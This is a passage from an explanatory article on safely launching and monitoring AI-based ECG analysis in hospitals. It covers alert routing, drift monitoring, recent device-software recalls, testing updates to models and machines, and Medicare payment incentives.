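Every alert also needs a clinician who is responsible for it. The doctor who ordered the ECG may have gone home, so an urgent alert should go to whoever is on duty, then to a second person if the first doesn't respond within a few minutes. An alert for possible valve disease can wait longer, but a clinician still needs to follow it up, particularly if the patient has already left. Shaulian and colleagues recommend linking AI-ECG results to suitable confirmatory tests. To do this, the hospital needs to reserve ultrasound appointments before launch. Staff can test the whole process by sending practice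 alerts, including some overnight.

Clinicians must not stop evaluating a patient just because the system's result is negative. A patient with continuing chest pain still needs repeat ECGs and blood tests, even if the system raises no alert. On the screen, "No alert; disease not ruled out" is safer wording than "normal", especially when the system checks for only one disease.

After the silent trial, it makes sense to start with one department. Staff there can find problems with the alerts while few patients are affected, and the hospital can keep its old process running for comparison.

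### Monitoring after launch

A system that works well at launch can become less accurate as patients, equipment or medical practice change, a problem researchers call drift. The American Heart Association recommends that hospitals set thresholds for retraining or retiring a tool if its performance declines. Confirmed diagnoses may take months to arrive, so it helps to also track earlier signs of trouble.

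| What to track | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Unclassifiable results, by machine and ward | Poor electrode contact, a faulty cable or a new filter setting |
| ECGs recorded but not analysed | A broken data connection |
| Alerts per 100 ECGs | Different patients, machines or software |
| Share of alerts followed up, and the delay | Alerts reaching the wrong person, or too few scan appointments |
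| Share of followed-up alerts confirmed | A less accurate model, or fewer undiagnosed cases |

Hospital-wide averages can hide a fault in one machine. Suppose 20 machines record equal numbers of ECGs and the system rejects 4% from each. If a damaged cable raises one machine's rejection rate to 40%, the hospital-wide rate rises only to 5.8%. Reporting the rate for each machine would make the fault obvious.

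Alert rates also vary by chance. If the system normally flags 6% of 500 ECGs a week, the average is 30 alerts, but anything from about 20 to 40 would be ordinary. A week with 50 alerts, or with only 5, would deserve an investigation. Staff are more likely to complain about too many alerts than too few, so the hospital should watch especially for a fall.

The share of alerts that are confirmed can fall even if the model hasn't become worse, because fewer undiagnosed cases remain as doctors diagnose the people it flags. A system with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a PPV of 32% when 5% of patients have undiagnosed disease, but only 19% when 2.5% do. To tell this apart from drift, the hospital needs to keep giving the reference test to a small random sample of unflagged patients. It also needs to combine several months of data before comparing subgroups, because otherwise most of the differences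 it finds will be due to chance.

### Two years of unseen alerts

A recall of Philips software shows why a hospital should monitor the whole route from the recording to the clinician. Patients wore heart monitors at home that sent ECG events to an application Philips and its subsidiary Braemar used to process them. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reports that some events received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician for review. Some of those events met the criteria for notifying the clinician who had ordered the monitoring, but no notification was sent, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025).

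The events included atrial fibrillation, pauses, ventricular tachycardia and heart block, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts*. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA had received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths linked to the problem. Such reports don't prove the software caused the harm. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category, although customers did not have to return any devices.

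A disabled analysis step in the application caused the fault. The FDA classified the cause as "use error", and Philips' *MCT update* calls it a "software configuration issue". The recall therefore doesn't show that a trained model misread ECGs, and an accuracy test on stored recordings might well have missed the fault. Comparing events received with events reviewed each day should have revealed it in far less than two years. Philips sent letters to customers in December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended, so a hospital can't rely on the maker to warn it quickly.

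A fault in the ECG machine can also assign a correct AI result to the wrong patient. In April 2026, GE began recalling version 3.00 of the software for its MAC 5 machines, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MAC 5 A4 Resting ECG Analysis System* (2026). Consumer Recalls USA's *GE Medical Systems China Co., Ltd. recalls MAC 5 A4* reports that GE recalled it because it had accidentally released unfinished software that could attach clinical information to the wrong patient.

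Recalls often apply only to certain software versions. For example, a July 2026 recall covers an ECG plug-in from version 10 up to, but not including, 10.1.0.18 (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Midmark IQecg Digital ECG*, 2026). A hospital that doesn't keep a list of its software versions may not know that a recall affects its systems.

### When the machines or the model change

The ECGs and reference results from the silent trial make a good test set for later versions of the model. Before an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on these ECGs and have a cardiologist review every case where their answers differ. The hospital should compare the results for each subgroup as well as overall. The maker should not use these ECGs for training, or they will no longer be a fair test.

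The purchase contract should require the vendor to announce every new version, including those released under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and let the hospital delay updates until it has tested them. The hospital also needs a way to return to the previous version and access to stored outputs to investigate mistakes.

Stored ECGs can't show the effect of a new recording machine. To measure it, staff can record a group of patients on both the old and the new machine within a few minutes, and repeat the recording on the old one as a baseline, as Hamada and colleagues did in their electrode study. If the system's answers differ more between machines than between repeats, the hospital should find out why before it replaces its other machines. It should run the same test when it changes a filter setting or updates the software on an existing machine.

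### Payment

In 2026, Medicare pays about $136 per AI-ECG assessment. It sets this rate by grouping the assessment with other outpatient services of similar cost, so the rate does not depend on evidence that patients live longer or even that the result is correct. Medicare can still refuse a claim if it doesn't consider the test reasonable and necessary for that patient, so a hospital should check the local coverage rules before counting on the money.

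A hospital paid for each assessment has a financial incentive to run the software often, but not to follow up the results. At $136 each, 5,000 assessments would bring in $680,000. If the software flagged 6% of the patients, 300 people would need further tests, but the hospital would earn the same amount if it arranged none of those tests. It would be sensible to set aside part of the payment for ultrasound scans and for staff to track the alerts.

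Few cardiovascular AI models have reached paid, routine use, said Mintu Turakhia, an executive at iRhythm, which sells patch monitors, in a keynote reported in MedAxiom's *Augmented Intelligence at the Point of Care* (2026). He argued that the main obstacle is now putting AI into practice rather than inventing it. That may be true for a system with good trial results. For many others, the hospital's own silent trial may be the first test on patients like those it treats, and the hospital should be willing to cancel the purchase if the results are poor.
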